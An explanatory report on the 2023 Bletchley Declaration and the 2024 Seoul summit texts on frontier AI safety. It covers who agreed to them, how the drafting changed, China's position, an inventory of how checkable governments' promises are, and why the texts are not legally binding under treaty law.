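# International declarations on frontier AI safety: what the Bletchley and Seoul commitments bind states to, and what they leave open

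## What are the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and who agreed to them?

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement by governments on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. South Korea and the UK hosted a follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments agreed to three more texts there: the Seoul Declaration, an annex to it called the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

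These four state texts are political statements of what governments jointly believe and intend, and none is a treaty. The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by sixteen AI companies about their own models, and no government is a party to them.

The parties differ from text to text. The most important difference is that China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but to none of the Seoul texts.

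### Frontier AI in 2023

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mainly with "frontier" AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". The UK government's introductory guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had already used nearly the same wording. The declaration also covers some "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a single task or a small set of tasks, where such a system could have harmful capabilities.

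In practice the term covered a small group of products. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its examples, but noted that future frontier systems might use another technology. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, called the wording "the government's chosen definition" and also took it to mean, as of October 2023, mostly very large transformer neural networks.

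The definition doesn't list models or set a threshold for computing power or test scores, so whether a given model counts depends on what else exists at the time. The word "today's" is also somewhat ambiguous. Read literally, it refers to November 2023, the date of the text, and every later model more capable than the best models of that month is frontier AI. Read as a moving standard, it covers only the leading models at any given time. The second reading fits the British guide better, since the guide discusses working out where the frontier lay and where it might advance to.

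Critics had already objected to the term "frontier". In July 2023 four AI companies launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken at face value, that excluded every model then on the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation. The governments' wording, "match or exceed", partly answers this complaint by including the leading models of the day, but the threshold still changes as models improve.

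### Why the UK called a summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 on a visit to Washington. Days earlier, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today (2023), policymakers were alarmed, and lawmakers had only begun to consider how to respond to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

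On 4 September, when the UK government (2023) set out its aims for the summit, it named international bodies already working on AI: the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. It therefore limited the summit to two kinds of risk: misuse, for instance where AI helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts outside human oversight. Officials argued in the introductory guide that existing forums and national governments were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and mass automation.

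The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed over which risks to prioritise, and that some suggested AI's wider social effects might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights. As a compromise, the declaration includes a paragraph on fairness, privacy, bias and similar matters, but most of its specific language concerns frontier AI.

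### How governments settle the wording

A summit declaration is a text that the governments at a meeting adopt together. The host's officials usually write a draft, send it to the invited governments, and revise it until none objects strongly enough to stay out. Ministers or leaders then adopt the final text, which they have usually seen well before they arrive. Because any government can decline to join, the wording tends towards what the more reluctant ones will accept.

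Before the summit, Bloomberg obtained a draft of the Bletchley declaration dated 16 October 2023. British officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, a week before the summit opened. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the draft referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models. The final version kept "catastrophic", which Sunak had wanted, but changed "significant" harm to "serious" and "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities".

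A second change was more substantial. According to The National (2023), the draft described AI systems that could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The agreed text omits both phrases and refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.) This wording addresses a similar concern but omits the possibility that systems might act to gain power. The two versions don't show which governments asked for the milder language.

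The Bletchley Declaration has no signature block either, and ends with a list headed "The countries represented were". British ministers and much of the press still described it as signed. The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to countries "endorsing" the text in one passage, while in another the technology secretary calls it an agreement "signed by attendees". A minister's written statement to the UK Parliament a week later, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes a declaration "signed by 28 governments". The British chair recorded that the countries attending agreed to the declaration, so there is little doubt that the listed governments consented, but "agreed to" is more accurate than "signed".

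Miscounting has added to the confusion. The list originally had 29 entries: 28 countries and the European Union. Some reports therefore gave 29 countries. *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gave 29 countries plus the EU, which was one country too many until New Zealand joined almost a year later.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

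One of the UK's stated objectives was a "forward process" for cooperation, and it announced the next hosts on the first day at Bletchley. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next full in-person summit about a year later.

The Korean meeting came slightly late and was larger than that description suggests. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video link, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The hosts also widened the agenda from safety to "innovation" and "inclusivity". *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found some merit in the criticism that these additions diluted what had set Bletchley apart from other diplomatic meetings on AI. Because leaders and ministers met separately, Seoul produced texts at two levels, with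 very different numbers of parties.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Parties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Governments attending the summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | A shared view of frontier AI risks, and cooperation on research and policy |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals |
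| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Leaders | The same 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation in the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks and thresholds for them; innovation; inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies | 16 companies at launch | How companies will assess and limit severe risks from their own models |

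The state texts are only weakly linked to the company promises. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that they exist. The leaders did not adopt the companies' promises as their own or undertake to check them. They used more approving verbs elsewhere in the declaration, where they "support" efforts to create AI safety institutes and "welcome" the Statement of Intent.

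Another document from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is easy to confuse with the declaration. It is a statement by the British chair, recording a meeting on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. A smaller group of governments met ten AI companies there and agreed on a plan for testing new models. China and most of the other countries in the Bletchley Declaration had no part in it.

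### Which countries are in which text

Ten countries and the EU agreed to the two leaders' texts. The countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States) plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The same group took part in the testing session on 2 November 2023. The annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the same parties. They are the only parties to all four state texts.

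Another fifteen countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and the Ministerial Statement but not to the leaders' texts: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

The Bletchley list has 28 names, and the list in the World and Japan Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has 27. The lists differ by five countries. Brazil, China and Ireland are only on the Bletchley list, and Mexico and New Zealand are only on the Seoul list.

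The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated the day before the Bletchley summit opened, includes New Zealand, but RNZ reported that nobody represented the country there. New Zealand's government agreed to the Ministerial Statement in May 2024 and then joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, presented the two texts as a pair in the government's announcement, which Scoop carried as *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. Mexico has not joined the Bletchley Declaration, at least on the British list, so the Ministerial Statement is the only one of the four texts it has agreed to.

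Ireland's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement probably matters less than it seems. The European Union is a party to the statement in its own right, so Ireland, as a member state, falls under whatever the EU does within its own powers. But Ireland has not itself stated the intentions that the statement attributes to each national government. Brazil has no such indirect connection. The statement gives no reason for either absence. Each country could have disagreed with the content, faced a delay in getting approval at home, or not sent a minister.

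### China's position

China's planned attendance at Bletchley was controversial in Britain. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He told the summit that large and small countries alike have "equal rights to develop and use AI", in a translation quoted by Reuters, and called for AI technologies to be made publicly available on open-source terms. The delegation's own account, in Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023), emphasizes a stronger voice for developing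 countries and an international mechanism with universal participation. The delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier. China agreed to the declaration the same day and was among the countries that welcomed a joint scientific report on frontier AI.

The organisers limited China's involvement. Chinese officials attended both days, but the South China Morning Post reported that they were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks. This was very likely the leaders' session on testing, which did not list China as a participant. Governments in that session planned to work on testing with others that had "aligned interests".

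Observers disagreed about how much China's presence mattered. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that anyone who saw the two powers coming together on AI was missing the larger picture, because the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China only two weeks before. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative countered that the United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms in 1968 and still agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". Trager's example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, but it gives less support to the declaration because the nuclear agreement, unlike the declaration, was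 a binding treaty.

The Seoul organisers repeated the Bletchley arrangement and invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS. That is enough to explain China's absence from the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent, which came out of the leaders' session. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain, because Chinese representatives from government, universities and companies attended in person and joined that day's safety discussions, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms. Yet neither that release nor the statement itself lists China as a party. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same on the day. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives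 signed ministerial and business statements, but the official lists contradict this for the Ministerial Statement.

None of these accounts gives Beijing's reason, so any explanation is inference. China may have objected to the process. Ministers wrote that they were building on priorities from the previous day's leaders' session, to which China was not invited, and a government may well hesitate to endorse the follow-up to a meeting that excluded it. China may also have objected to the substance, since the Ministerial Statement goes into much more detail than the Bletchley Declaration about severe risks and the thresholds for them. Its stated preference for a body open to all countries could also be a reason. Bad relations with Washington are a weaker explanation by themselves, because they were already bad in November 2023, when China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

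### Which parties have frontier developers

A government has most power over a model when the developer is on its own territory, and few of the parties are in that position. As a rough guide to whom the UK regarded as the leading developers in 2023, the ten companies at the Bletchley testing session were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eight had their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind worked from London but belonged to an American group, and Mistral AI was French. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry organisations on the summit's wider guest list were American.

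China was the other main centre. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University described it to Henshall as one of the two major players, although he thought its best-known chatbot still trailed ChatGPT. Alibaba and Tencent were on the Bletchley guest list. Model developers from Canada, Germany, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were too, but the declaration defines the frontier so loosely that whether their systems belonged there is a matter of judgement. No company from Chile, Kenya, the Philippines or Rwanda was on the list.

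What each party can deliver depends on whether frontier models are developed in its territory. In the Ministerial Statement, governments accept a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". The United States can act on that directly, but it barely applies to Chile or Rwanda, though both can still make rules for how people use AI at home, contribute to research and press for information. Under the testing plan from Bletchley, governments would likewise see to the testing of models built in their own countries and share results, where they safely could, with countries where the models were going into use. Most of the parties therefore depend on a few others, above all the United States, for any check on a model before its release.

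China's absence from the Seoul texts matters for a different reason, which is that China has AI developers of its own. At Bletchley, its government agreed that developers of frontier AI have a strong responsibility to test their systems, and that tools for safety testing belong on the countries' shared agenda. But it is not among the governments that accepted a role in outside evaluations of models built in their own countries, either in the testing session of 2 November 2023 or in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the UK, the sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul came from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, so at least one Chinese developer made commitments there even though its government agreed to none of the summit's texts.

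## What do the texts say governments will do?

The four state texts contain about thirty passages in which governments say what they will do. Most concern cooperation, research or domestic policy-making. Very few include a date, and several describe work that governments were already doing. Before judging whether a government has kept a promise, a reader has to decide whether the passage is a promise and what would count as keeping it.

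Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored G7 governments on their summit promises every year since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out their rules for what counts as a commitment. A statement must be distinct from others, specific enough to measure, about the future, politically binding, and about what the members themselves will do. Whether it qualifies often depends on the verb. "Will", "pledge" and "intend to" count, and "support" counts in some contexts, but "welcome", "note", "advocate" and "look forward to" do not.

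These rules fit the AI texts imperfectly. The manual's verb lists leave out "resolve" and "plan", which governments used for some of their main promises on AI. The lists also exclude "we look forward to meeting again in 2024", the only sentence in the Bletchley Declaration with a deadline.

The inventory below is therefore broader than the Toronto method would allow, and includes any passage in which governments describe their own future action. A promise is checkable here if an outsider with public information could tell whether governments had kept it, usually because it involves a meeting, an institution or a published document. It is dated if governments gave a year or tied it to a scheduled event. (The Toronto researchers also treat "by the next summit" as a deadline.)

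### The Bletchley Declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration, the parties "resolve" to work together for safe AI, intensify and broaden their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international research network, and sustain a global dialogue. They also set out a two-part agenda for frontier AI.

The first part of the Bletchley Declaration's agenda is to identify safety risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them, which governments would maintain as AI improves. All the parties would do this together, but the declaration sets no deadline and doesn't specify what they would produce. It doesn't mention the joint scientific report that many of them welcomed at the same summit. Outsiders can see whether such reports are published, but they can't tell when an understanding becomes "shared".

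Under the second part, each country would build its own risk-based policies to ensure safety. The governments list supporting work that includes ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing, expertise inside government, and scientific research. This part is easier to check, because anyone can look up whether Chile or Japan has adopted a policy on frontier AI. It is harder to judge whether the policy is enough, because the governments set no minimum content and a short strategy paper could qualify as easily as a statute with penalties.

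The promise to support a research network is weak. The network "encompasses and complements existing and new" collaboration between countries, so projects that already existed count as part of it. Governments had arguably kept this promise on the day they made it, and it's hard to see what would break it. The promises to "sustain" a dialogue and to "continue" research have the same problem. The Toronto researchers class both verbs as weakly binding, because a government that uses them promises no more than it was already doing.

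"Intensify" is a stronger verb, but nobody recorded how much cooperation there was in November 2023, so there is no baseline. The promise to broaden cooperation to more countries is easier to verify, and New Zealand's later decision to join is one piece of evidence that cooperation did broaden.

Governments kept their promise to meet again in 2024 by meeting in Seoul that May. The promise was easy to keep because South Korea had already agreed to co-host.

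### The two leaders' texts from Seoul

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three Seoul texts with their paragraph numbers. The firmest verb in the Seoul Declaration is in paragraph 7, where leaders say they "will actively include" a wide range of people and organisations in conversations about governing AI. "Will" is a strong verb by the Toronto lists, but it adds little here because almost any conference with varied participants would fulfil the promise.

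Paragraph 4, on safety institutes, has more substance. Leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". An outsider can check whether a government has such a body and whether it has grown. But leaders did not say that each of them would have an institute, and a government without one could point to a research programme instead. The sentence also requires nothing new, since it covers only "existing and ongoing" efforts. Leaders also "strive" to promote joint safety research and to share good practice between these bodies.

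Leaders recognised the importance of "interoperability" between governance frameworks, the laws, policies and standards that each country applies to AI. Interoperability roughly means that a company could satisfy one country's rules without starting again for the next. The leaders also advocated for frameworks that foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI, but did not say that they would change or align any particular rule. Other paragraphs cover continued support for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, and closer work with the UN and other bodies. Leaders also looked forward to a third summit in France, without giving its date.

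The Seoul Statement of Intent is more detailed about the work itself. In paragraph 2.3 the same leaders express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, and paragraph 2.4 lists what those steps "may include":

- making use of existing initiatives;
- strengthening each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance;
- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks;
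- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together;
- setting up shared technical resources;
- promoting good security practices in research.

Several of these would be easy to check. Institutes that test a model together usually publish something about it, and a shared record of incidents would be visible to its users. But the words "may include" make the list optional, so a government could do none of the seven things and still be consistent with the statement, provided it took some other step in the same direction.

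Paragraph 2.5 is the only place in the four texts that mentions governments reporting on their own progress. The governments intend to coordinate their efforts to "define priorities, report progress" and promote international standards, among other aims. They don't say who would receive the reports or how often, so private briefings between officials would satisfy the paragraph.

The statement closes with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It does not specify members, tasks or a date. Outsiders can still recognise a network once it has a name and members, and governments launched one later that year.

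### The Ministerial Statement

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the most specific safety language of the four texts, and much of it describes governments' roles. In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognise "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. They also recognise an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations, meaning tests by someone other than the developer. By recognising these roles, ministers accept the tasks as theirs, but they do not say when they will carry them out or how far they will go.

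An outsider could more easily check whether a government has a framework for managing risk than whether it has promoted evaluations. A framework normally exists on paper, as a law, regulation or official guidance, and a researcher can look for it country by country. "Promoting" evaluations could mean a legal requirement, a research grant or a minister's speech, so nearly every government could claim to have done it.

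In paragraph 1.6, governments plan to share good practice and evaluation datasets through their safety institutes or similar bodies. An evaluation dataset is a collection of questions or tasks for testing a model. Outsiders could confirm that institutes had shared one if the institutes announced it, but the lack of an announcement would not show that they hadn't, because institutes can also exchange data in confidence. In the same paragraph, governments plan to work together on guidelines for safety testing. If no guidelines were published, that would be stronger evidence that the plan had not been carried out, since guidelines are of little use unless testers can read them.

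The most specific promise is in paragraph W3. Governments plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards. They also plan to define the capabilities that could create such a risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. The summit took place in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, so governments had about nine months.

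This promise specifies who will act, what they will produce and by when. But it only requires proposals, which the governments could have delivered in full without agreeing on any thresholds. Contemporary accounts often made the promise sound firmer. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described a commitment to develop shared thresholds. The UK government's press release likewise described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", although its next paragraph correctly mentioned an "ambition of developing proposals".

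In paragraph W2, ministers also resolve to advance future scientific reports on AI risk, and look forward to the final version of the first report before the French summit. Anyone could check whether that report met its deadline, but ministers called it independent, so its publication does not count here as an action by governments.

The word "committed" appears four times in the Ministerial Statement, always under innovation or inclusivity. Ministers are committed to making AI resources easier for small firms and researchers to obtain, promoting AI education, and supporting advances in the technology. On safety, they use "recognize", "acknowledge", "plan" and "aim". The difference is probably deliberate, since officials negotiate verbs closely, but it shouldn't be overstated, because the "plan" on thresholds is specific enough to fail, while the commitments on innovation and inclusivity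 are too general for anyone to show that a government had broken them.

### What governments ask of companies

Some of the strongest language in the four texts is about companies. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. Ministers at Seoul encouraged developers to assess, prevent and remedy harm, and to consider how much energy their systems use. Under the Toronto rules, these statements are not commitments, because they concern what companies should do and do not bind the governments.

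Governments also did not say in any of the four texts that they would require companies to do these things. The "frameworks for managing risks" in the Ministerial Statement could include legal requirements, but ministers left that choice to each country.

The Bletchley Declaration's agenda for national policies includes "increased transparency by private actors" that develop frontier AI. Companies would provide the information, but the item's place on the agenda implies that governments would do something to obtain it. The declaration does not specify how, so governments could pass a disclosure law or simply write to the companies.

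One line of the UK press release on the Ministerial Statement blurs this division: countries "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". But in paragraph 1.4 of the statement itself, ministers "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing the misuse or misalignment of highly autonomous models, including by working with developers on safeguards. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, described the division more clearly in the same release. She said companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe.

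### How the qualifiers narrow each promise

Many of the promises contain a phrase that lets each government decide how far the promise applies to it. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the Bletchley Declaration, three times in the Statement of Intent and once in the Ministerial Statement. The Seoul Declaration uses neither phrase, but its verbs are so mild that its promises need little qualification.

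At Bletchley, governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrase "as appropriate" applies only to "act", so governments agreed without reservation to study the risks but remained free to decide whether to act on them.

The Bletchley Declaration qualifies its agenda item on national policies twice. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country that requires developers by law to test their models and one that publishes voluntary guidance would both be acting consistently with the declaration. A country that has done very little could argue that its circumstances don't yet call for a policy, perhaps because no developer of frontier models works there. That argument would be reasonable for Rwanda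 and much less so for the United States, but the wording allows both to make it.

Other qualifiers have a practical purpose. Governments plan to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and they have good reasons not to share everything. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a test becomes much less useful if developers can train their models on the questions. But only the institute holding the data decides what is appropriate, so an institute that shares nothing can give the same explanation as one that withholds only its most sensitive material.

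A condition can also narrow a promise. Ministers accepted a role in promoting external evaluations of models that "could pose severe risks", but in the same paragraph they left the question of where risks become severe for later work. Evaluations are one of the main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a government that wanted to avoid the issue could decline to promote them on the grounds that it had no evidence of severe risk.

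Some sentences also put several steps between the government and the result. In paragraph 2.3 of the Statement of Intent, leaders say they intend to take steps towards fostering a common understanding by "endeavouring to promote" compatible methods. They could make an honest effort at each step and still end up with incompatible methods.

Parties as different as China, the United States and the EU probably would not have agreed without qualifiers. The EU also needed its own wording, so the declaration ends with a note that references to "countries" include international organisations acting within their powers.

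Precision also matters in binding treaties. Rajamani argues in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations in the Paris Agreement* that the court's reading strengthened countries' duties under the 2015 agreement in several respects, including language and precision. A court is unlikely to do the same for the AI declarations, so each government will continue to decide for itself what "as appropriate" means.

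### Who was supposed to check

The four texts do not give anyone the job of checking what governments have done, or commit governments to reviewing their progress at a later summit. The Toronto researchers treat a commitment to such a review as a distinct feature of some G7 and G20 commitments.

At Seoul, the hosts planned to ask "a limited number of participants" in the leaders' session how they were fulfilling the Bletchley commitments, according to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This was a modest attempt at follow-up, and the leaders who agreed to the Seoul Declaration represented well under half of the Bletchley parties.

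Regular meetings may put some pressure on governments even without a formal review. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credited the summits' regular schedule with keeping participants accountable, though this is partly the view of insiders because their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. But they also recommended extra meetings between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. In a follow-up with the same main title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still depended on informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat.

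This leaves outsiders to check whether governments do what they agreed. In early 2026 Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* announced that the organisation, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society, would track what participants had agreed at each AI summit and how far they had carried it out. Outsiders have tracked G7 commitments for longer. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), for example, assessed what members had done about an AI commitment a year after they made it. But this kind of tracking works only when a commitment is specific enough to check.

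The table sorts the promises in the four state texts on that basis. Some placements are debatable, and dividing the sentences differently would change the total. The middle group is defined generously, because it includes promises where an outsider could confirm that something exists but not whether it is adequate. "Parties" means all the governments that agreed to a given text, including the EU.

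| Group | Text and paragraph | Who would act | What they say they will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated and checkable | Bletchley | Parties together | Meet again in 2024 |
| Dated and checkable | Ministerial, 1.2 and W3 | Parties, with companies, civil society and academics | Develop proposals on risk thresholds and dangerous capabilities before the AI Action Summit |
| Checkable but undated | Bletchley | Parties together | Broaden cooperation to further countries |
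| Checkable but undated | Bletchley | Each party | Build risk-based policies |
| Checkable but undated | Seoul Declaration, 4 | Each party | Support efforts to create or expand safety institutes or similar bodies |
| Checkable but undated | Seoul Declaration, 9 | Parties together | Meet in France |
| Checkable but undated | Statement of Intent, 3 | Parties, with "key partners" | Develop an international network |
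| Checkable but undated | Ministerial, 1.2 | Each party | Establish frameworks for managing risk |
| Checkable but undated | Ministerial, 1.6 | Safety institutes or similar bodies | Work together on guidelines for safety testing |
| Checkable but undated | Ministerial, 1.6 | Safety institutes or similar bodies | Build partnerships with each other |
| Checkable but undated | Ministerial, W2 | Parties together | Advance further scientific reports on AI risk |
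| Uncheckable | Bletchley | Parties together | Work together to ensure safe AI |
| Uncheckable | Bletchley | Parties together | Intensify and sustain cooperation on frontier risks |
| Uncheckable | Bletchley | Parties together | Build a shared scientific understanding of risks |
| Uncheckable | Bletchley | Parties together | Support a research network that includes existing projects |
| Uncheckable | Bletchley | Parties together | Sustain a global dialogue and continue research |
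| Uncheckable | Seoul Declaration, 3 | Parties together | Continue to support the Hiroshima code of conduct |
| Uncheckable | Seoul Declaration, 4 | Parties together | Promote joint safety research and share good practice |
| Uncheckable | Seoul Declaration, 3 and 6 | Each party | Advocate for governance frameworks and recognise the value of compatibility |
| Uncheckable | Seoul Declaration, 7 | Parties together | Include a wide range of people in conversations on governance |
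| Uncheckable | Seoul Declaration, 5 and 8 | Parties together | Strengthen cooperation, including through the UN and other bodies |
| Uncheckable | Statement of Intent, 2.2 | Each party | Use shared scientific assessments to guide policy |
| Uncheckable | Statement of Intent, 2.3 and 2.4 | Parties together | Take steps towards a common scientific understanding, with seven options |
| Uncheckable | Statement of Intent, 2.5 | Parties together | Coordinate their efforts and report progress |
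| Uncheckable | Ministerial, 1.2 | Parties where developers build frontier models | Promote external evaluations |
| Uncheckable | Ministerial, 1.4 | Parties, with developers | Work on safeguards against misuse and misalignment |
| Uncheckable | Ministerial, 1.6 | Safety institutes or similar bodies | Share good practice and evaluation datasets |
| Uncheckable | Ministerial, 2.1 to 2.4 | Each party | Support AI innovation and access to AI resources |
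| Uncheckable | Ministerial, 3.1 to 3.3 | Parties together | Promote AI education, inclusion and beneficial uses |
| Uncheckable | Ministerial, P2 and W4 | Parties together | Take "meaningful steps" and guide AI towards good uses |

Only two of these thirty promises are both dated and checkable. One was to hold a meeting that already had a host. The other, to develop proposals on thresholds, is the only dated promise in the four texts that directly addresses the risks of frontier AI.

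## Are the declarations legally binding?

The Bletchley Declaration and the three state texts from Seoul create no treaty obligations. A government that ignores them does not break international law, and other governments cannot respond by suspending obligations they owe to it. Lawyers call such texts non-legally binding instruments.

The conclusion that the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement are not legally binding rests on how governments worded and adopted them, since neither text contains a sentence saying so. The same reasoning applies to the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent, which use even milder verbs.

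### The treaty test

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the basic rules on treaties, defines a treaty in Article 2(1)(a) as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever the agreement is called. This definition covers only states, but a 1986 convention has a parallel one for agreements that include international organisations such as the EU.

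The two AI texts easily meet part of this definition, since they are in writing and governments agreed to them. It is harder to tell whether they are "governed by international law". In a 2024 United Nations report, the French international lawyer Mathias Forteau explained that states can also make written agreements that establish no rights or obligations, and that these are not treaties. The difference is whether the governments intended to bind themselves legally.

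Forteau leads a project on non-legally binding agreements at the International Law Commission, an expert body that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to codify and develop international law. The Commission took up the topic in 2023 and provisionally adopted its first five draft conclusions in 2026. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) gives their wording. They define a non-legally binding agreement as a written one that "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' intention. If they did not state it, lawyers can establish it by assessing other elements together, case by case.

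Many governments now avoid the problem by stating in a text that it is not binding. Under draft conclusion 5, such a clause is "normally sufficient" to show what they intended. Fife (2026) explained in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that "normally" leaves room for texts with contradictory clauses, such as a text that disclaims legal force but sets up a procedure for settling disputes. The reverse case matters more for the AI texts. According to Santalova, members of the Commission emphasised that the lack of a disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding.

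These conclusions are provisional. In 2027, Forteau is due to propose a list of the elements that show intention, along with conclusions on the legal effects of non-binding agreements. UN member states were due to begin debating the Commission's report on 26 October 2026, according to the Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

### How courts infer intention

The International Court of Justice has had to decide several times whether an informal document was a treaty. Forteau's second report, published by the United Nations in 2025, traces how the Court's approach changed. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the Court looked above all at the terms of a joint communiqué and the circumstances in which the two governments drew it up. By 2018, in a dispute between Bolivia and Chile, it asked whether the terms, subject matter and negotiating conditions showed an intention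 to be bound. It found no legal obligation in the agreements that Bolivia relied on.

Other cases show that a document can be binding despite a modest title or an informal format. The Court held in 1994 that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, and saw no need to consider what Bahrain's foreign minister might have intended. It later treated the Maroua Declaration, in which Cameroon and Nigeria traced part of their boundary, as a treaty. States normally want legal certainty about a boundary, but not about a plan to study a new technology.

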